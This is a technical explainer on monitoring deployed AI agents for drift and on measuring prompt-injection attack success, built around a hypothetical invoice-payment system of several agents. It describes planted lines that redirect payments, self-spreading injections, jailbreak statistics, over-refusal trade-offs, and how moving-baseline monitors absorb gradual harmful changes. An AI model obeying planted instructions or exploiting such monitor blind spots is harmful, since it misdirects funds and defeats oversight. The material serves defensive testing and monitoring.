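A gambler who places fair bets has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning €1 into €20. An alarm set at €20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the operator checks the balance after every graded invoice. If the rate is 80% from the start, the balance reaches €20 after about 70 graded invoices on average.

Keeping this guarantee means that a fault takes longer to detect if it starts late. While the system works normally, the money usually shrinks. After 1,000 normal invoices it is typically around 10⁻¹⁶ euros, and a fall to 80% would then take about 900 more invoices to trigger the alarm. CUSUM avoids this delay by topping the money up to €1 whenever it falls below that, which on a logarithmic scale is the max(0, …) in the formula. The top-ups make the bets unfair, so a false alarm will eventually occur.

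An operator can use both CUSUM and a sequential test. CUSUM suits alarms that prompt an engineer to look at some traces, because an occasional false alarm does little harm. A sequential test is a better basis for a disruptive step such as taking the payments agent offline.

### Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring

The betting example assumes that somebody has graded every invoice correctly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes PPRM, a sequential method that needs only a few human labels and supplements them with many model predictions. "Risk" here means the average error, such as the share of invoices that the system pays incorrectly.

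The estimate has three parts:

R̂ = η·Jᵤ + H − η·Jₗ

H is the error rate people find in a small labelled sample, Jₗ is the rate the model finds in the same sample, and Jᵤ is the rate it finds in a larger, unlabelled sample. The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the model.

For example, a clerk and an LLM judge grade the same 100 invoices. The clerk finds errors in 12 and the judge in 9, so the judge's rate is three percentage points too low. The judge also grades 1,500 other invoices and finds errors in 8%. With η = 1, the estimate is 8% + 12% − 9% = 11%. If the judge later becomes more lenient, Jᵤ and Jₗ fall by the same amount on average, so the change cancels out of PPRM's estimate.

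PPRM averages these estimates over all steps since monitoring began, and subtracts a margin to obtain a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk. The margin is wide enough for the bound to hold at all steps at once with a chosen probability. An upper bound U₀ on the normal risk comes from data collected before launch. The alarm goes off when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where ε is the deterioration that the operator will tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. This holds however poor the model's predictions are, as long as the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same traffic. If the clerk graded only invoices that suppliers had complained about, the guarantee would no longer apply.

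Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled items per step. They gave an image classifier increasingly noisy pictures and, in a separate test, gave a small language model questions that became harder from step 200.

| Task | Step at which the running risk exceeds the limit | PPRM alarm | Alarm with human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 600 | About 760 | About 800 |
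| Answering questions | 280 | About 500 | About 530 |

PPRM shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160 in the image test and from 250 to 220 in the question test. In the question test, this saved 30 human labels but used about 7,500 model predictions. At five minutes an invoice, 30 labels would take a clerk two and a half hours. A method that used no human labels didn't raise an alarm in the image test.

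Better labelling models lead to earlier alarms. In the question test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. These figures use a version that sets η from the previous 60 steps of data. With η fixed at 1, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with human labels alone.

The experiments allow a total false-alarm probability of 25% by default, and the delays would be longer under stricter settings. Neither test involved agents, and the deterioration was artificial. To make the questions harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only those that a larger model of the same family had answered incorrectly.

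The running average is a larger problem for a system that runs for years. Suppose the success rate falls by ten points exactly one year after launch, and the operator tolerates a fall of five. Even if the operator knows the success rate exactly, the average since launch exceeds the tolerance only after another year. Zhang and colleagues designed PPRM for persistent degradation, but an operator can't wait a year to detect it. Restarting the monitor every month would solve the problem, but each restart would add a new chance of a false alarm. If that chance is limited to 5% a month and the months are independent, the chance of a false alarm within a year could reach 46%.

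### Fixed and moving baselines

The comparisons so far have used a fixed baseline, but agents with memory should change as they learn. If a supplier moves, an agent that still gives the old address is wrong, even though its behaviour is stable.

Helm and colleagues built a control chart for groups of such agents. The operator regularly sends every agent the same M questions and converts the answers to embeddings. Averaging over repeated answers to each question gives a table of numbers X for each agent at each time. The distance between two such tables is

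D = ‖X − X′‖ / M

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. From these distances, a standard technique called multidimensional scaling draws a map on which agents that answer alike are close together. A second round of scaling compares the whole group at different times and reduces it to one number per time. The operator then applies the usual limits μ ± kσ to that number.

In the main simulation, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on these ten, the level of guessing. Agents that favoured recent memories were much more accurate, but their position on the chart kept moving.

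Helm and colleagues tried two baselines for the agents that learned. With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms even though the agents were only keeping up with changing facts. Most readings stayed within the limits when they used a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps.

The moving baseline has its own weakness, which is that it absorbs lasting changes. Helm and colleagues prove that if a metric shifts once and stays there, the alarm rate returns to its normal level as soon as the window contains only readings from after the shift. In practice the alarms stop much earlier. Let δ be the size of the shift and f the share of the window that comes after it. The baseline mean has then moved by fδ, and the mixture of old and new readings also widens the limits. With k = 3, the average new reading is outside the limits only if

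(1 − f)δ > 3 · √(σ² + f(1 − f)δ²)

This is impossible once f reaches 10%, however large the shift is.

With hourly readings and a two-week baseline window, the double payments that raised transfers per invoice from 1.00 to 1.04 would set off alarms for at most about a day and a half. If the fault began on a Friday evening, the alarms might stop before anyone returned to the office. Using CUSUM with a moving baseline only postpones the problem, because the sum keeps what it accumulated while the shift entered the window but then stops growing. For a quantity with a known correct value, such as one transfer per invoice, the baseline should stay fixed at that value.

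A moving baseline can also absorb harmful changes if they are gradual enough, so an operator shouldn't rely on it alone for security.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful change. They prove the conflict only for their own kind of chart. The proof assumes that normal readings are independent and have a constant distribution, which they acknowledge was not true even in their simulation. To repeat the simulation hundreds of times, they replaced the language model with a simple rule that looks up stored answers. The rule reproduced the model's behaviour well in a direct comparison, but agents that plan and use tools may behave differently.

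The scaling in the published charts uses all time points together, so each position depends partly on later data that an operator wouldn't have yet. Live use requires a map fixed in advance, which Helm and colleagues discuss but don't test. The charts also don't show which agent has changed.

The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that has access only to the agents' answers. But a company also knows when it opened the Polish branch, and a clerk can check whether the invoices from Poland are correct. It would be practical to keep two charts, one with a moving baseline to catch sudden faults and one with a fixed baseline to show how far the system has moved since launch. When the fixed chart raises an alarm, someone compares the alarm's date with the list of approved changes and grades a sample of invoices. If the results are good, the operator records a new fixed baseline.

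### Calibrating the threshold

The formulas for control charts and CUSUM assume a known distribution. For more complicated measures, such as distances between embeddings, the operator has to find out how much they vary when nothing has changed.

*Recursive Governance* uses resampling to decide when a measured change is real. Its drift measure is the distance between the average embedding of an agent's written reasoning in the last 100 runs and the average over a larger set of approved runs, 500 for the agents with the highest risk. The operator draws 500 approved runs at random with replacement, draws another 100 in the same way, and records the distance between the two averages. The operator repeats this 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the recorded distances.

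The sample sizes are important. A common shortcut splits the 500 approved runs into two halves and measures the distance between them. The expected size of the drift measure under chance alone is proportional to

1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

in live use, but to

1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

for the two halves, so the shortcut makes the threshold too low. In the simulation, it flagged about 90% of high-risk agents whose behaviour hadn't changed. The rate is so high because each embedding has 128 dimensions. Random variation largely averages out over that many, so the distance for an unchanged agent is almost always close to its expected value, which lies above the shortcut's threshold. For the agents with the lowest risk, which have only 50 approved runs, the same shortcut makes the threshold too high.

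In the paper, a distance between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold leads to a human review. A larger distance, or a review that stays open too long, takes the agent out of service. This two-step response is sensible because the threshold sets the rate of false alarms per window but does not limit their total over time. With four agents, a 5% rate and daily checks, the operator should expect six false alarms a month.

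The test was too easy to show how well the thresholds work. The simulation used random vectors instead of a language model's output, and the drift was artificial. The ten unchanged agents had distances of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold, while the seven drifted agents had distances of 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. No agent fell in between, so almost any threshold from 1 to 3 times the calculated one would have separated the two groups perfectly.

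Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, uses a moving baseline instead. The method standardizes about fifteen metrics against their recent values and combines them into five scores, for example for efficiency and safety. It compares each score S with a weighted average θ of its past:

θₜ = λSₜ + (1 − λ)θₜ₋₁

An alarm goes off when the difference between S and θ exceeds a multiple of the score's recent standard deviation. Shukla recommends choosing the multiple and the other settings during a period of normal operation to produce the desired rate of false alarms.

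With Shukla's default of λ = 0.25, θ covers 90% of the distance to a new level within eight steps. It therefore adapts to lasting changes even faster than the 200-step window in the simulation by Helm and colleagues. If the quiet period contains a fault, the calibration also treats that fault as normal.

A second alarm looks at all five scores together, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the scores usually move in relation to each other. For two standardized metrics with correlation ρ, its square is

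D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose latency and token count have a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above normal, the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 4.4, below the 1% alarm threshold of 9.2. If latency is two above and token count is two below, D² is 40. Separate three-sigma charts would miss this combination, which might mean that the provider's servers have become slow. A joint alarm also replaces many separate checks with one, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, 600 checks a day still produce about six false alarms.

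Shukla reports that, compared with fixed thresholds, the method reduced the detection delay from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds and the false-positive rate from 4.5% to 0.9%. These figures come from ten runs of simulated workflows into which Shukla injected drift. When the method had to detect 95% of anomalies, its false-positive rate was 7.5%, against 18.6% for fixed thresholds. An operator who wants to miss very few anomalies therefore cannot realistically expect a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

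Shukla also describes 8,400 events from a real office assistant, in which two people labelled the anomalies. These could have been the most useful evidence, but the paper gives no separate results for them. Shukla reports that the method saves 2.3 to 3.9 seconds over fixed thresholds across all types of anomaly, but the saving calculated from the figures for injected goal drift is 6.7 seconds.

An alarm threshold that works on one system may fail on another. *KAISEN* (2026) applied CUSUM to medical risk models and compared thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations. The alarm missed changes in some patient groups, where it raised almost no false alarms, and raised false alarms in other groups, where it missed no changes. The paper therefore recommends no default and advises calibrating the threshold on data from the population the system serves.

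A rule for detecting drift that was developed on one language model can miss drift in another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected drift in 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure detected drift in 11 of the 18 for Llama and 16 of the 18 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without drift.

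An operator who switches to a new model should therefore rerun the fixed test set and also recalibrate the alarms. A baseline of 200 hourly readings takes just over eight days to collect. The old thresholds are unreliable during that time, so it makes sense to have clerks grade more invoices than usual.

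## Measuring how often attacks succeed in tests

The operator stages attacks on a copy of the invoice system, connected to a dummy bank, to see how the system would respond to a planted line that nobody has sent yet. Alarms on live metrics can't show this. The attack success rate is the share of these attacks that reach the attacker's goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. How the operator defines one attack can change this rate more than a new model would.

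### The denominator

An attempt is one run of the system with one attack text in its input. A scenario is a task combined with an attacker's goal, for example paying a packaging bill while the attacker tries to redirect the money. Suppose the operator writes 20 scenarios and makes 50 attempts in each. In four scenarios the attack succeeds 12, 10, 5 and 3 times, and in the other sixteen it never does. The same 1,000 runs produce three different rates:

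| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | pass@k with k = 10, averaged over the scenarios | 15% |
| Scenarios ever broken | 4 / 20 | 20% |

The pass@k formula, which suited programming tasks but not payments, suits attackers too, because they need only one success.

Published success rates also vary widely depending on what is counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4% per attempt. The paper defines its rate as successes per user session and reports an average of 12.7%. The rate per scenario was 100%, because participants got every model to violate every policy they targeted.

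### Repeated attempts

A rate of 1% per attempt can mean very different things for an attacker who tries again. If every attempt has the same independent 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose that attacks always succeed in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is again 1%, but the share of scenarios with at least one success in 100 attempts is still 1%, because repeating an attack doesn't change its result. That share can understate the risk, because an attacker who learns which scenarios are weak can target them and succeed every time.

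For m scenarios with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the rate after k independent attempts in each is

(1/m) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

For a given average success rate per attempt, the chance of success within several attempts is highest when all the probabilities are equal. Real systems lie between the two cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the chance had been the same in every scenario, the figures would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Attacks on the model must therefore have almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

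Comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts (k) is a common mistake. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study of two methods for making a chatbot comply with harmful requests. One method scored 89% using the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the other scored 31% using a single answer. Even if each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success 98% of the time. They also found that repeating requests 50 times, without any special method, got one Llama 2 model to comply with 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised methods had scored 88% in an earlier study with a different judge.

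### Zero successes and wrong verdicts

Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. The highest true success rate p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 1%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, and at 1% an attacker who sends 1,000 malicious invoices can expect ten payments. A handy approximation for n attempts is 3/n.

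The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If these scenarios are an independent sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of vulnerable scenarios is 2.3%. Repeated attempts within one scenario add much less information than new scenarios. For example, if 300 failed attacks consist of 30 attempts in each of ten scenarios, up to 26% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable at the same confidence level. These limits also apply only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

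A judge's mistakes distort attack success rates just as they distort task success rates, and when the true rate is low, they can make up most of the measured rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. The measured rate is then 2.4%, almost five times the true one. Repeated attempts make this worse, because even on a system that nobody can break, the same judge would have an 87% chance of counting at least one success in 100 attempts. In the invoice system, the operator can avoid the problem by checking which account received the money at the dummy bank.

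### What to measure alongside it

An agent that stops working whenever a document looks suspicious has a low attack success rate but is of little use. The operator therefore also needs to measure the share of attacked runs in which the agents still finish the user's task. If an attacker has altered a genuine €4,180 bill, the best result is that the system still pays the supplier, using the account on file. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a tool that discards any document it flags. PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own defence, but the agent it protected completed only 16% of the users' tasks. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model in front of each tool call, reports attack success and task success together for this reason.

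False refusals are a separate problem because they also occur when nobody attacks. At 10,000 invoices a day, a 1% false-refusal rate sends 100 harmless invoices to a clerk, who would need more than eight hours to review them at five minutes each. To measure them, the test needs legitimate invoices that contain instructions, such as a request to quote a reference number with the transfer. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* uses, includes helpful instructions from third parties.

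Developers report similar trade-offs for requests from users. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often. According to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer unnecessary safety blocks than its predecessor, but an operator can't tell how many remain without knowing the predecessor's rate.

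An average also hides how severe the successful attacks are, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, points out in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its average success rate was 57% over five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. Some goals succeeded much more often than others. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and very damaging, while stealing files succeeded less often but would still be serious. For the invoice system, the operator should report a separate rate for each goal and enter it with the corresponding loss in the risk formula.

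The number of attempts an attacker needs matters because repeated attempts can take effort or risk detection. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 200 at a success rate of 0.5% and about 12 at 8.5%. An attacker whose text sits on a public website may get thousands of attempts with no extra effort, but someone who sends 200 altered invoices to one company risks alerting its accounts department.

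### From AgentDojo to public competitions

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark that many later tests use or extend. It has 97 realistic tasks, which are combined with attackers' goals to make 629 security test cases. An agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or team chat. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attack text appears where untrusted data would normally be, such as in the body of an email. After each run, code checks the final state, for example whether money has moved. The benchmark also tests whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when a user asks for it directly, because an agent too weak to do the damage would otherwise look secure.

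*AgentDojo* calls its own attacks relatively simple, and CAISI found that stronger attacks succeeded much more often. In results published in January 2025, its staff tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on the benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of office tasks, and CAISI tested them on other office tasks that it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model, so the increase came from better attacks. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three environments.

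CAISI also tried each of the five attacks 25 times, which raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance of success on every attempt, the average would have risen to almost 100%, so the attacks kept failing for some combinations of task and goal.

The 2025 competition replaced a few expert testers with a crowd and offered $171,800 in prizes over a month, covering 44 scenarios. Indirect attacks, which reach the agent through outside data, succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct attacks 5.7%. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks from the competition and ran them on 19 models. A single attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten broke nearly all of them for most models. These figures are not comparable with the 3.4% from the competition itself, because the selected set contains only attacks that had already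 worked.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition limited to indirect attacks. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, 0.5%, but attacks on it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and attacks on it succeeded in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

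In most scenarios, these rates count an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave a final answer that concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases, and its final answer also met the success criteria in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. The 16% is the more relevant figure for a company whose payment has gone to a criminal, though concealment affects how long the fraud goes unnoticed.

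Other features of the competition raised the rates. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Attackers who can respond to the agent over several turns might do better. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the attempts were not independent and the paper's confidence intervals are too narrow. For agents that use tools, the interval runs from 4.68% to 4.96%.

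### Results in the system cards of 2026

In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by other sources. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and for the coding test of Opus 4.8, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported the rest. "IPI" is a benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

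| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attack tool, no safeguards | 7.03% | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | IPI | No figure | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | IPI | No figure | 20.0% within 15 |

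The setting and the safeguards around the model matter as much as the model. Safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, and the rate against Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. The newer Opus 4.8's higher rate in coding could come from a change in the model, a better attacker or harder scenarios, and the published rates alone are not enough to tell which.

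According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the IPI benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. If every scenario counts equally, Opus 5's 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts could come from a 2% chance in every scenario, or from a single weak scenario in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 56% of the time. The success rate for one attempt is 0.2%. If that risk were spread equally across scenarios, the rate within 15 attempts would be about 3%. If it all came from one scenario, the rate would be 2.1%. The result therefore looks more like a few weak scenarios than a small risk everywhere. A company would want to know which scenarios those are and whether they resemble its own work.

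*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the robustness of OpenAI's model as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect attacks is therefore 2.87%, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5, but Opus 5's figure allows 15 attempts. If OpenAI's figure is a rate per attempt, 15 independent attempts could succeed anywhere from 2.9% to 35% of the time, depending on how evenly the failures are spread. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. That doesn't show how well Astra resists instructions planted in an invoice.

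Results from independent tests on a common set are easier to compare. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan runs each new model on the same benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's success rates for prompt injection within 15 attacks, which range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia and has worked on tests with several of the developers it ranks.

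### Tests of one agent and systems of several

AgentDojo, CAISI's tests and both competitions put a single agent in each scenario, and nothing in the published descriptions of the system-card benchmarks suggests that they differ. A good score for the model behind the document reader is therefore little help in predicting whether an attack would get through the whole chain from PDF to payment. The policy checker might stop the attack by comparing the bank account with the one on file, but it might also be more likely to act on the reader's message than on the PDF itself.

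An operator can test the whole chain and record where each attack stops. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts, the document reader copies the attacker's account number 50 times, the policy checker rejects 30 of these, and the payments agent pays the other 20. The attack success rate is 5% for the reader and 2% for the whole system. If a later edit to the checker's prompt stops it from comparing accounts, the system's rate rises to 5% while the reader's stays the same. Operators need separate measures of how far an attack spreads after it first succeeds.

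### Why an unchanged attack set ages

Suppose the operator collects 500 attacks at launch, and 100 of them succeed. Engineers train a filter on those 100, and at the next test only five of the 500 get through, so the success rate falls from 20% to 1%. If newly written attacks still succeed 18% of the time, the operator is only slightly safer, because attackers have no reason to keep using the old ones. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attackers can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

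Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that static benchmarks create a false sense of security. Zou's organisation, Gray Swan, has an interest in this view because it runs competitions that offer an alternative. However, the rise in attack success from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests supports it.

Training a model on a larger collection of known attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, researchers trained a small model separately on attacks found by two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Against new attacks, the model trained on the larger collection failed in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the one trained on the smaller collection in up to 11. Chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers'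 explanation is that many of the attacks in the larger collection were rewordings of one another. A vendor's claim to have tested against thousands of attacks is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many are distinct.

The score also depends on which model the attacks were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. An operator who reuses attacks collected on a weak model to test a strong one could measure 0% and learn almost nothing about how well the strong model resists other attacks. A low score on the 95 attacks that the competition's organisers published should be treated with the same caution, because they chose ones that had not worked on any closed model.

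New models also have an advantage on old sets of attacks, because nobody has yet searched for attacks against them. In the rerun, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro had been in the competition, so the set included attacks chosen because they had worked against it. This explains only part of the gap, because the organisers kept at most nine attacks per model and scenario, or 369 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of these worked in the rerun, the remaining attacks must have succeeded against it about 36% of the time.

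A benchmark can't distinguish good systems from better ones when they all score close to the maximum. TechFeed reports that the IPI benchmark replaced the one built from the 2025 competition because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the older benchmark.

### Keeping scores comparable over time

An operator needs both a frozen attack set and a refreshed one. The frozen set serves the same purpose as the fixed test set of invoices, which is to reveal changes in the system. The refreshed set contains attacks that testers have recently written for the current system, so it comes closer to the risk the company faces now. One of Anthropic's earlier system cards makes a similar distinction, with separate sections for a fixed benchmark and for adaptive attackers. The two rates are most useful together:

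| Frozen set | Refreshed set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The system has become harder to attack |
| Falls | Stays the same | Defences have improved mainly against known attacks |
| Stays the same | Rises | Attackers have found new weaknesses |
| Rises | Rises or stays the same | The system has lost some of its protection |

This table works only if the testers have the same budget each time, including attempts per scenario, working hours, prize money and knowledge of the prompts and tools. Help Net Security's article shows how much the budget can matter. Existing attacks succeeded against the researchers' best-defended small models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 tries succeeded up to 10% of the time, though on tasks chosen because they were easy to attack.

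If an automated tool writes the attacks, its version is also part of the budget. A new version with a stronger model could raise the success rate even if the invoice system hasn't changed. Running both versions once on the same system would show how much of the rise is due to the tool.

The operator can use the same method when replacing the frozen set. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes results for Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is a fair comparison. Opus 4.5's 4.7% per attempt can't be fairly compared with Opus 5's 0.2% because the attacks were different.

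Detecting small improvements requires many attempts. By the sample-size formula for success rates, an operator needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each version, spread over many scenarios, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 2% to 1% per attempt. At the prices Mint reports for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 2,300 runs of the invoice system would cost only about $260. Skilled attackers cost more. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had a prize pool of $40,000 for three weeks of attacks.

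## Measuring how an attack spreads from agent to agent

In the staged test of the invoice system, attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the document reader and 2% of the time against the whole system. The operator could not have predicted the 2% by testing each agent separately. Suppose the operator gave the altered PDF directly to the policy checker and found that the checker also failed 5% of the time. Multiplying the two rates would give 0.25%, an eighth of the actual rate. The calculation fails because in normal operation the policy checker reads the document reader's message, not the PDF, and may trust that message far more.

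Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. The failure modes they describe include errors that cascade through a network, agents that reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them, and agents on similar models that fail on the same inputs. The guide focuses on unreliable agents and leaves out adversarial scenarios, but an attacker can benefit from all of these failures.

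### How a planted line reaches the bank

| Agent | Reads | Accepts without checking | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Supplier's email | Nothing from other agents | Forward files |
| Document reader | PDF | The label "invoice" | Fill in the five fields |
| Policy checker | Five fields, purchase order | The account number | Approve the bill |
| Payments agent | Approved fields | The approval | Move money |

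Each handoff hides where the account number came from. In the PDF, the number is a claim by whoever wrote the file. In the document reader's message it is an extracted field, and after the policy checker it is part of an approved invoice. The attacker can therefore use the payments agent's permission to pay. This can happen even though the permissions look sensible, since the document reader is exposed to text from outsiders but can't pay anyone, and the payments agent never sees the PDF.

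Only the document reader has obeyed the planted line here. In a self-spreading attack, the planted text also includes an instruction for each agent to pass it on, so the next agent can become compromised too. Before counting compromised agents, the operator must decide whether an agent counts as compromised once it receives the attacker's text, acts on it, or passes it on.

### What to measure

The share of agents reached is the number of compromised agents divided by all agents, and it depends heavily on what counts as compromised. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that travel in shared documents, separately counts agents whose memory contains the attacker's goal and agents that also retain enough of the instructions to spread it. For one model, the shares were 98% and 71%, respectively.

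The number of steps to a privileged tool is the smallest number of handoffs between an agent that reads outside text and an agent whose tools can do serious damage. In the invoice system it is two, because the document reader passes work to the policy checker, which passes it to the payments agent. The operator can count the handoffs from the system's design without staging an attack. If someone lets the payments agent open PDFs to settle queries, the number falls to zero.

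*Recursive Governance* defines a failure's reach as all agents downstream of it. In a simulated inventory of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents that depended on it and left ten running. These counts follow from the definition, so they give a worst case rather than a measurement of how far the failure spread. Even the worst case may be too low, because the dependency diagram may omit connections such as shared memory.

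The loss of task success is how far the success rate falls when one agent is faulty. If the invoice system normally pays 90% of test invoices correctly, but 60% when the document reader is faulty, the loss is 30 percentage points, or a third of the invoices it would otherwise have paid correctly. The operator should repeat the test with each agent as the faulty one, because a faulty router might delay many invoices, while a faulty document reader might cause fewer but costlier errors.

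### The reproduction number in a large network

Now imagine a company with thousands of agents that exchange messages and documents. The reproduction number R is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. If each compromised agent contacts c others and succeeds with probability p each time, then

R = c · p

With four contacts and a 20% chance at each, R is 0.8. The first agent compromises 0.8 others on average, these compromise another 0.64, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is

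1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

At a 30% chance, R is 1.2, so each round is larger than the last on average. After ten rounds, the expected total is about 32 agents.

Individual outbreaks differ greatly from these averages. When R is 0.8, the first agent compromises nobody in 41% of cases (0.8⁴), but the total has a standard deviation of about nine agents, so a few outbreaks are much larger than five. When R is 1.2, the spread still has a chance q of dying out by itself. Each of the four contacts must either fail or start a chain that later dies out, so q is the smallest solution of

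q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴

which is about 60%. An operator who stages one attack and sees it fizzle out has learned very little about whether R is above 1.

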